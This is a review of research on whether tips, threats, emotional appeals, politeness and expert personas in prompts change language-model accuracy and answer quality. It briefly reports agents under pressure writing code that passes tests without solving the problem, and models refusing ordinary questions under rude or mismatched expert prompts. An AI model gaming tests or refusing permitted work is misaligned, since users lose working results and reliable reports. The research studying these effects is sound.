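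Each average came from only five answers, and the test measured their length. A longer program may be more complete or may just contain more comments, and nobody ran the programs to find out. Even so, the result spread quickly. The same month, Bsharat and colleagues published 26 "principles" for prompting, which included promising a tip for a better solution and telling the model that it would be penalised. People judged the answers to about 20 questions for each principle.

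Some later informal tests used clearer criteria. In one from early 2024, GPT-3.5 was prompted to write very short stories about unlikely combinations of subjects, with a strict length limit. The results were inconclusive on whether bribes and threats brought the stories closer to the required length. Keeping to a length limit is easy to score, but even if tips helped a model do so, that would be little evidence that they help it answer a physics question.

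In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on the *All-In* podcast that "models tend to do better if you threaten them", according to Search Engine Journal's coverage of a study that tested this claim.

### Wharton's test of tips and threats

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the third of Wharton's Prompting Science reports, tested eight additions to a baseline prompt. Two promised a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Three threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy if it answered wrongly. One was "This is very important to my career!"

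The remaining two prompts were longer. The "Email" prompt looked like a message between two people and said that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The "Mom Cancer" prompt cast the model as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment, said that the expert's predecessor "was killed" for not checking their work, and promised a billion dollars for doing the job well.

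Meincke and colleagues tested five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, the only reasoning model of the five. They used all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They ran each question 25 times under each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 335,250 answers.

Most average effects were close to zero. The table shows how many of the eight additions produced a statistically significant difference from the baseline, in either direction:

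| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 |

Of 80 comparisons, 15 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about four. Fourteen of the 15 involved the two Gemini models, so at least some of these additions probably do affect those models' scores. But threats did not reliably improve scores in the way Brin's remark implies.

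The "Email" prompt sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro and significantly lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on GPQA. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models often replied to the email instead of answering the question.

The "Mom Cancer" prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 points, but no other model showed a comparable gain, and neither did Gemini 2.0 Flash on GPQA. It is also hard to tell which part of the prompt caused the gain, because the prompt combines an expert role, a sad story, a death, a billion-dollar reward and an instruction to complete the task fully. Researchers would have to test these parts separately, on new questions, before crediting the sad story or the reward.

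As in Wharton's first report, small average effects hid larger changes on individual questions. On GPQA, scores on single questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 28. On MMLU-Pro, they rose by as much as 28 and fell by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions an addition to the prompt would help with, so they advise people to write simple, clear instructions.

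The study cannot rule out small benefits. In one GPQA comparison, which tested the career sentence against the baseline on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the margin of error was about 2.5 points either way, so the study could have missed a real gain of one or two points on a particular model. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the questions were hard enough to leave plenty of room for a large improvement, and only one addition produced one, on one model and one test set.

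### Effects that accuracy tests do not measure

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for a letter, advice or software than to ask it multiple-choice physics questions. Emotional language could change the results of these everyday tasks without changing test scores. There is less evidence on these tasks, and it is less consistent.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, asked people to write a company's public statement about an unsafe toy with the help of GPT-4o. After the first draft, each participant asked for improvements twice. Some did so while praising the model, some while expressing anger and some while telling it to be ashamed. Others kept a neutral tone. Raters who did not know which group a text came from scored the improvement from 1 to 5:

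| Tone of the requests | Average rated improvement |
|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| Neutral | 2.84 |

Raters scored answers to praising and angry prompts statistically significantly higher than answers to neutral prompts, but this was not true of blaming prompts. The answers did not differ significantly in length, so the raters were not simply rewarding longer texts.

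This is some of the best evidence that emotional language can help, but the experiment did not isolate emotion. Participants wrote their own requests, and someone told to sound angry may also say more about what is wrong with a draft. The effect remained after controlling for the length of the requests, but length is a poor measure of how useful feedback is. A stronger test would use the same criticisms in every condition and change only the tone. The researchers also excluded 64 of 200 participants for not following the instructions, which may have left the groups less comparable.

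In a second task, the model advised the company on whether to warn customers if doing so might eliminate 200 jobs. The effects of tone on this advice had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.053 and 0.056). The paper is also inconsistent about which tone made the model give less weight to the company's interests, naming anger in the abstract but blame in the results section. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that an angry user gets different ethical advice.

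*Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* graded written answers to neutral, supportive and threatening prompts on qualities that included accuracy, depth and creativity. Neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, and supportive ones made quality more variable. Bernays and colleagues instead found an advantage for praise. The results may differ because their study measured how much a draft improved over a conversation, which depends on the feedback as well as the tone.

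Encouragement may also make a model more agreeable. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on factual questions changed by about 2% or less. They also asked the model to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, with and without emotional text in the prompt. When the prompt included encouragement that the model itself had written, the response to a mathematical solution was more positive than the response without it 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With expressions of insecurity written by the model, the figure was 27%.

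More positive responses are a problem for someone who wants to know whether a solution is right, though they aren't necessarily worse. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the differences they found were statistically significant. They also used GPT-4o mini to write most of the emotional prompts, produce the responses and judge them, so their results may be specific to that model. Encouragement written by people had a weaker and less consistent effect.

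Almost nothing is known about how emotional appeals, tips and threats affect long tasks in which a model works as an agent, writing and running code over many steps. Effort in these tasks could be measured, for example, by how many approaches the agent tries, how often it checks its work and whether it stops early, but none of the tests above measured these things. A sentence in the prompt that has no effect on multiple-choice answers could still affect a long task if it changes an early decision that later steps depend on.

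Pressure might also make an agent's work worse while making it look better. An agent that cannot meet the stated requirements honestly can sometimes write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Pilot experiments on very small open models found more signs of such shortcuts when the follow-up message applied pressure than when it was calm, but they included only 20 conversations for each tone. A proper test would require running leading models on the same long tasks many times with and without the pressure, and inspecting the finished code as well as the test results.

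## Does it matter whether a prompt is polite or rude?

Every prompt has some level of politeness. Since 2024, researchers have variously reported that rudeness makes answers worse, makes them better, or makes almost no difference.

### Eight levels of politeness in three languages

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. The most polite English prompt began "Could you please answer the question below?" The rudest called the model a "scum bag" and added "you know what will happen if I see any reasons."

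The English test used 5,700 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing would score about 25%. These were the scores, in percent:

| Politeness level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (politest) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 52.2 |
| 5 | 58.1 | 78.2 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 |
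| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 |

The rudest prompt did the most damage to Llama 2, partly because the model refused to answer some questions. In one reply it objected to "questions that contain threatening language or use derogatory terms". A model that refused 45% of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as at level 2 would score about 28%. A version of Llama 2 without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant scored 54.7% at the politest level and 51.2% at the rudest, so that training probably caused most of the drop.

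GPT-4's scores show no steady trend, and it did slightly better with the rudest prompt than with the politest. Its largest change between neighbouring levels was a drop of 5.2 points from level 4 to level 3, whereas chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.8 points. So the wording mattered, but rudeness can't be the reason, because the score rose again at level 2. The level 3 prompt included the odd instruction "You must follow the order", which may have confused the model.

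The prompts also differed in more than tone, since the politest made giving reasons optional and the level 4 prompt forbade it. Yin and colleagues marked an answer as correct if the right option appeared anywhere in the output, so a model could gain points by discussing several options. This may explain some of Llama 2's advantage at the politest levels.

In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest with the second-rudest prompt (52.0%) and lowest with the rudest (44.8%). In Chinese, it scored about 2.5 points lower with the politest prompt than with those in the middle. GPT-4's scores varied by less than 1 point in Chinese and by 2.4 in Japanese.

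The team also reported more stereotyped judgements with very rude prompts in several tests. They gave the model pairs of sentences that differed only in a detail such as "old" or "young", and counted a pair as biased if the model judged the two differently. A pair also counted as biased if the model refused to judge one sentence but not the other, so refusals may explain part of this result too.

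### Fifty questions and a gain for rudeness

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported the opposite effect. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, and the answer key. They put each question to GPT-4o in five tones and ran the set ten times per tone. The prefixes ranged from very polite, such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", to very rude, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Average accuracy rose at every step from very polite (80.8%) to very rude (84.8%).

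These insults are much milder than "scum bag", and the prompts that contained them were not rude throughout, because every prompt, whatever its prefix, included the sentence "Please answer this multiple choice question."

On a 50-question test, a gain of 4 points is a gain of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones in pairs, using the ten run scores for each, and found significant differences in eight of the ten pairs. But every run used the same 50 questions, so the result may not hold for others. (A later section covers a reanalysis of this result.)

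### The same prefixes on 1,446 questions

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) reused one very polite and one very rude prefix from that study and used no prefix for the neutral tone. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in three sciences (anatomy, astronomy and biology) and three humanities subjects (US history, philosophy and law).

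They compared the tones question by question. Let D_i(t) be the share of runs in which the model answers question i correctly under tone t. The mean difference between tones t₁ and t₂ over N questions is

Δ = (1/N) Σ [D_i(t₁) − D_i(t₂)]

and its 95% confidence interval is

Δ ± c · s/√N

where s is the standard deviation of the N differences, a measure of how much they vary from question to question, and c is close to 2.

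On 311 philosophy questions, GPT-4o mini scored 3.11 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 5.41 points. That interval implies that the score differences on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so tone made a large difference to some questions. With the same standard deviation and only 50 questions, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, and a 4-point gain for rudeness could easily come from the choice of questions.

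Very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, higher in 5 and the same in 4. Rudeness lowered scores significantly in only three of these comparisons, by 3.11 points for GPT-4o mini in philosophy, 3.22 for Llama 4 Scout in philosophy and 1.93 for Llama 4 Scout in law. GPT-4o mini also scored significantly lower in philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones, by 2.14 points. In total, four of the 54 comparisons within subjects were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

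The evidence against rudeness is strongest for Llama 4 Scout on the three humanities subjects combined. It scored 1.94 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones (interval 0.74 to 3.14). This result would remain significant after a correction for all 18 comparisons that Cai and colleagues made on combined subjects. Tone had no significant effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash in any comparison.

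Large changes on individual questions also cancelled out in Wharton's comparison of "Please" with "I order you to". Meincke and colleagues list GPT-4o's ten largest shifts in each direction, which range from 22 to 63 points. Together, these 20 shifts would change the average over all 198 questions by only 0.4 points.

### The original researchers' retests

Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Mind Your Tone*, put their 50 questions to GPT-4o again in February 2026, with ten runs per tone as before:

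| Tone | First test | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The advantage of very rude prompts over very polite ones shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, and neutral prompts now did worst. On the same questions, GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone, which left little room for tone to make a difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 84% with neutral prompts, 90% with very polite ones and 92% with very rude ones.

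The follow-up also included 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added extreme flattery and threats to make seven tones. In July, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested the same models on the same questions, but with new prefixes of roughly equal length and an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives both sets of results in percentage points. The spread is the best score minus the worst across all seven tones.

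| Model | Very polite minus very rude, May paper | Very polite minus very rude, July paper | Spread, May paper | Spread, July paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.2 | +0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | +2.3 | −0.7 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | +0.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +5.6 | +0.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |

In the May paper, tone strongly affected two of the four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did worst with flattery and GPT-5-nano with threats. Most of those differences were gone in the July paper. Written reasoning may have made the models less sensitive to the opening words, much as it removed most of the benefit of repeating a question. But the opening words had also changed, so we can't tell from the two papers which change was responsible. Not every model became less sensitive, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral prompts in the May paper and best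 with them in July.

Tone had a larger effect on answer length, which matters to customers who pay by the token. GPT-4o wrote an average of 286 tokens after the very polite prefix and 223 after the rude one. However, the rude prefix included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is an instruction to be brief. A polite request for a short answer might shorten the answers just as much.

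### Politeness and the quality of written answers

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) studied requests for explanations, such as "Explain quantum entanglement." Their PLUM corpus contains 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, in five styles: friendly, deferential, direct, blunt and condescending. A blunt prompt might begin "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?" They sent every prompt to five models under three conditions, producing 22,500 responses: with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after an impolite one.

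Software rated each response on eight qualities, including coherence, grammar, depth and readability, and averaged them into a score from 0 to 1. None of the eight ratings checks whether the explanation is true. These were the highest-scoring styles:

| Model | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Condescending | Direct | Blunt |
| GPT-4o mini | Direct | Friendly | Blunt |
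| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Friendly | Deferential | Blunt |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Direct | Condescending | Blunt |
| Llama 3 | Blunt | Deferential | Blunt |

Many of these leads are small, and in three of the 15 cases a different style leads if you average the more detailed scores in the paper's appendix. Mehta and colleagues found that style made a consistent difference across the five models in Spanish (p = 0.0005), but not in English (p = 0.21) or Hindi (p = 0.49). In English, the tone of the earlier conversation mattered more, with scores 0.03 higher after a polite conversation than after an impolite one (p = 0.02).

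The researchers suggest that the Spanish result reflects a cultural preference for directness. The scoring may also explain it, because the readability formula and grammar checker were designed for English. The depth rating also looks unreliable. For friendly prompts in Hindi, GPT-4o mini's depth was 0.000 with no earlier conversation and 0.967 after a polite one. That jump alone adds 0.12 to the overall score, more than the gap between the best and worst English styles for any model.

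### Which disagreements can the study designs explain?

The main tests differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Test items | Rudest wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models | 5,200 to 5,700 questions per language | Insult and threat | Large losses on some models |
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2025 | GPT-4o | 50 questions | Mild insult | Very rude 4 points above very polite |
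| Cai and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | 1,446 questions | The same mild insult | Very rude 0.3 to 1.4 points below very polite on combined subjects |
| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 198 questions | A command | Averages close to equal |
| Mehta and colleagues | Five models | 500 requests per language | Everyday rudeness | Best style for quality varies |

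Differences in wording and model can explain why only the 2024 study found a collapse in accuracy. Its rudest prompt was abusive enough to trigger refusals, which count as wrong answers, and Llama 2 was especially likely to refuse. GPT-4's accuracy fell only slightly with the same prompt.

The PLUM results need not conflict with the others, because they concern a different outcome. A blunt request could make an explanation more readable without making it more accurate. Differences in language explain less of the disagreement, because the accuracy studies disagree with each other even when they all use English.

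Cai and colleagues used the same prefixes as Dobariya and Kumar but did not find the gain that Dobariya and Kumar had reported, so wording cannot explain the difference. The models and the questions both differed, and either could be the reason. GPT-4o showed almost no difference between very polite and very rude prompts on the 570 MMLU questions, which suggests that the questions mattered.

None of this explains why the gain also vanished on the original 50 questions. In the first test, GPT-4o scored at least 82% with neutral prompts in all ten runs, but in February 2026 it averaged 80.4%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to produce such a drop. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the researchers may have used different settings.

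In Wharton's experiment, Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions, opening with either "Please" or "I order". They counted a question as passed if the model answered it correctly in most runs. GPT-4o's pass rate was 4.0 percentage points higher with "I order" than with "Please" (p = 0.065), while GPT-4o mini's was 6.6 points lower (p = 0.006). The first difference could be chance, but the second would remain significant after a correction for the six comparisons the team made between these openings. The experiment does not show why "Please" worked better with the smaller model.

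## Does telling a model to be an expert make it more accurate?

A persona is a role that a prompt tells a model to play. In the most popular version, someone with a physics question begins the prompt with "You are a world-class physicist", hoping for a more accurate answer.

A language model produces text that resembles its training data, in which physicists presumably get physics right more often than the general public does. Telling a model to be a physicist might therefore make its answers about physics more accurate. But companies already train their chat models to give correct answers by default, and the instruction doesn't teach the model any physics. If the default answer is already the best the model can do, the instruction can't improve it.

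The companies' own guides helped spread the claim. In the earlier guide where it promised better accuracy, Anthropic also called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts with Claude" and said the right role could turn Claude into a "virtual domain expert".

### What the original study measured

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of a suitable expert for each instruction, then answer the instruction with that description in the prompt. GPT-4 compared these answers with ordinary ones on 500 instructions. It rated the expert version better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary version better in 23%.

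These figures are based on GPT-4's ratings of the answers, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. The expert answers were 28% longer on average (138 words against 108), and language models acting as judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The researchers also tried a fixed sentence telling the model to imagine being an expert in the field, which is much closer to what most people type. Answers with that sentence averaged only 109 words.

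The custom descriptions also contained information about the task. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", the description of the expert mentioned a "central nucleus containing protons and neutrons" and electrons orbiting it in shells, which is most of the answer. Any improvement could have come from this information rather than from the expert role. Vaugrante and colleagues found no significant gain when they tried expert descriptions on questions with known answers.

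### A paper that reversed its conclusion

The study with the most roles has two versions with opposite conclusions. The first, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* (Zheng, Pei and Jurgens, 2023), tested 162 roles, from lawyer and chemist to best friend and mother-in-law, on 2,457 MMLU questions. It reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20% over a prompt with no role. The three models were small, with 1.3 to 11 billion parameters.

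The 2024 version, retitled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, again tested 162 personas, this time on 2,410 questions and nine open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 70 billion parameters or more. No persona reliably improved accuracy over a prompt without one.

The change of models is one likely reason for the reversal. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, changing the persona had little effect on which questions the model got right. Flan-T5, an older model that appears in both versions, was more sensitive to the persona.

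The prompts also changed between versions. In the first version's printed templates for Flan-T5, only the persona prompt lists the answer options, while in the 2024 version the persona and control templates match. The omission may be only loose notation. But if the control prompt really lacked the options, the model could only guess an option number, and almost any prompt that included them would have done better.

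Even if no persona helps on average, choosing the right one for each question could still help. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing, such as taking the persona most similar to the question, training a classifier on earlier results and asking the model to pick. In the 2024 version of their paper, these methods did little better than choosing at random.

Picking the best persona for each question after seeing the answers produces a much higher score, but this isn't evidence that each question has a right persona. A model guessing at random would almost certainly answer a four-option question correctly at least once in 162 attempts.

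### World-class experts and four-year-olds

Basil and colleagues tested six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told the models to be "world-class" experts in fields such as physics, law and economics. For contrast, they also told them to be a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" and a toddler who "thinks the moon is made of cheese".

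No expert persona significantly improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas produced no significant gain for five of the six models, and the team counted nine significant losses. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with all five expert personas in that test. The engineering expert raised its score by 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 14.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model in the same family, showed no such gain.

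Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the model that did better on MMLU-Pro with the "Mom Cancer" prompt in Wharton's third report. That prompt also told the model it was an expert, so the two gains may have the same cause.

Matching the expert to the subject didn't help either. On GPQA, the team tested expert personas from the question's own field, a neighbouring field (such as mathematics for a physics question) and an unrelated field. None did significantly better than the baseline.

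Every prompt in these tests, including the baseline without a persona, came with the system prompt "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." If such praise helps, the baseline may already have had some of the benefit. This is probably not why the expert personas didn't help, because Zheng and colleagues' 2024 control prompts had no such sentence and their personas didn't help either.

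Personas with little knowledge hurt accuracy more than expert personas helped it. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA. The toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 9.8 points on GPQA when it played the young child. With dozens of comparisons, a gain like this can easily be luck, and nobody has proposed a reason why playing a child would help a model answer graduate-level science questions.

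A mismatched expert persona can also make a model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to act as an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. These refusals fit the assigned role, but a user who wanted an answer would have done better without the persona.

### Tailored experts and irrelevant details

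*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result for expert personas. It tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks. Expert personas caused no significant drop in performance on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert.

That range is less impressive than it sounds because it includes every task on which the persona made no significant difference. In the best case, personas tailored to each question, such as "expert in ancient history", improved Llama-3.1-70B's score on 37% of tasks and lowered it on none. With even narrower experts, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

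Luz de Araujo and colleagues also estimated the average effect across all models and tasks, using a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that allows for differences between models and tasks. A fixed persona such as "You are an expert in biology" had no statistically significant effect. Tailored expert personas produced a small but statistically significant gain of about 0.8 points for each step towards a narrower specialism, such as from mathematics to real analysis.

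A tailored persona also includes information about the question's topic. One of the narrow experts specialised in "properties of the ceiling function", which tells the model what knowledge the problem requires. To find out whether the expert role itself improves accuracy, researchers would need to compare this persona with a plain statement such as "This question is about the ceiling function."

These results are compatible with Wharton's. Both studies found no reliable benefit from a fixed expert persona, the kind people usually write. Wharton didn't test expert personas tailored to each question, and its margins of error were too wide to detect gains of a point or two on a single model. For the engineering expert on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the margin was nearly 6 points either way. The subjects may also matter, since Wharton's questions were mostly in science and engineering. In *Principled Personas*,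 expertise helped or made no difference in history across all nine models, but it hurt or made no difference in physics and engineering.

The more surprising finding concerned details that should not matter at all. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is red", using 12 names and six colours in total. They measured robustness by the worst result in each group:

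Robustness = min over p in I of [M(p, T) − M(∅, T)]

where M(p, T) is the score on task T with persona p, M(∅, T) is the score with no persona, and I is the set of irrelevant personas. If three names changed a score by +1, −1 and −6 points, the robustness would be −6.

In the worst of many combinations of persona, model and task, an irrelevant detail lowered a score by almost 30 points. Using the lowest of 12 scores also exaggerates the typical harm, because that score will usually fall below the baseline by luck alone. Some of the largest drops may also come from the fixed text patterns the team used to extract answers. But names and colours also lowered scores significantly on average, which can't be explained by selecting the worst case.

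If a made-up name lowers the score, an expert persona can beat "Your name is Gustavo" without being any better than no persona, so researchers need a control with no persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance and found that some lacked this control. Fifteen of the 21 tested only OpenAI's models, often without naming the version.

The team tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of their answers. This instruction and two related methods reduced the problem in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but generally lowered the scores of the smaller ones.

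Some models can lower their performance to fit a role, leaving out what they know in order to sound uneducated. On 51% to 88% of tasks, the largest Llama and Gemma models scored higher the more education the persona had. Wharton's results with the toddler persona fit this pattern. However, asking a model to play an expert can't give it knowledge it lacks.

### Deeper answers that are harder to follow

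Accuracy on test questions is only one reason to use a persona. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that the role "doesn't really matter" for factual work, but that personas are "still immensely useful" because they change the kind of response people get.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, measured some of these changes. They gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions, such as whether chest pain on the stairs is a cause for worry and how raising interest rates brings down inflation. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced them:

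| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| One-line expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role chosen to fit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

Although the averages are almost identical, expert roles made the answers deeper and less clear. They hardly affected accuracy. These results are partly unsurprising, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology. Whether a reader prefers these answers will depend on whether they find the extra terminology useful or want a simple explanation.

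The effect also depended on the type of question. On requests for advice, the detailed role scored slightly higher overall than no role (4.40 against 4.38). On requests to explain a concept, it scored lower (4.32 against 4.44). These differences are small and come from one model and one judge, so they give only a rough idea of when a role is worth adding.

### Are personas bad for knowledge and good for everything else?

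Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) propose a general rule in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*: personas interfere with knowledge that a model acquired in its initial training on large amounts of text, but help with behaviour it learned later, when its developers trained it to follow instructions and suit users' preferences.

They tested this on small open models, using MMLU for knowledge and MT-Bench for general quality. MT-Bench consists of 80 short conversations on subjects from writing to coding, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Two of the models, whose names begin with R1, are reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. These were the results with an expert matched to each subject:

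| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

These results fit the first half of the rule. MMLU scores fell for all five models. In a separate comparison, a label of about five words lowered the score from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long description lowered it further, to 66.3%.

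The size of the largest loss is doubtful, however. Llama's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The "expert" persona for these questions was only a helpful assistant, and the same persona lowered Llama's score on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects by just 6 points. A more likely explanation than lost knowledge is that Llama gave many of its answers in a form that the scoring procedure could not parse.

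The second half of the rule has less support. MT-Bench scores rose in two models, barely changed in two and fell sharply in Mistral. Hu and colleagues report that on Qwen, expert personas raised scores in categories such as science and reasoning and lowered them in coding. But each category has only ten questions. On one question about rolling two dice, Mistral's score fell from 9 to 1.5 when it played a mathematician. A drop that size on a single question lowers a category's average by 0.75, which is more than the changes they report for Qwen in science, reasoning or coding.

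The other behaviour that Hu and colleagues count as learned late in training is refusing harmful requests. A "safety monitor" persona made the three ordinary models refuse more often, by 2 to 9 points on average. The full version of this persona assigns a role but also includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". The two reasoning models refused almost nothing with or without the persona.

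### A cost in every model and a gain in some

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast between a general effect and a model-specific one. The researchers collected real conversations in which people had given a chatbot a role and then a task, and rewrote each request both with and without the role. Both versions included the same one to three formal requirements, such as using no commas or writing an exact number of sentences. A language model playing the user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

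In one example, the task was to show how Python code could help detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The model described a standard prediction method when given no role. When the prompt included the role "as a data scientist", the model dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that the large amounts of fluid usually used to treat sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

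A program checked the formal requirements, and the largest Qwen model rated the depth of the answers. The table shows the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | Met all requirements, no persona | Met all requirements, persona | Expert depth, no persona | Expert depth, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
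| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 3.26 | 3.25 |

The other three were smaller Qwen models, and their results resembled those of the largest one. In all eight models, the persona reduced the share of responses that met the formal requirements by 17 to 30 points. Expert depth rose strongly in the four Qwen models, less in Gemini and GPT-5.4, and not significantly in Llama (p = 0.11) or Claude (p = 0.81). Testing only Qwen would therefore suggest that personas make answers much more expert, while testing only Claude would suggest that they do nothing for depth.

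A program did the checking, so that loss does not depend on a judge's taste. Longer answers don't explain it either, since adjusting for length left the effect almost unchanged in the Qwen models. The losses were largest for requirements that apply throughout the text, such as avoiding certain words or keeping to a set length, and smaller for those that affect only the outer structure, such as adding a title. Ji and colleagues suggest that the detail and explanation that a persona encourages conflict with such requirements.

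The result still needs to be replicated with new prompts. The eight models met the requirements 75% to 89% of the time without a persona, but only 52% to 60% of the time with one. The models, though very different, may all respond to a persona in much the same way. Or the persona prompts may share some feature that made certain requirements hard for every model, in which case the loss would be smaller with other prompts.

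Ji and colleagues also found that most models were slightly more likely to make specific claims with no support in the conversation when given a persona, although GPT-5.4 was slightly less likely. Such claims appeared in 7.3% of the largest Qwen model's responses with a persona, and about a third of the claims were statistics. In the Qwen models, the difference disappeared after an adjustment for response length, so the persona seems to have added unsupported claims mainly by making the answers longer.

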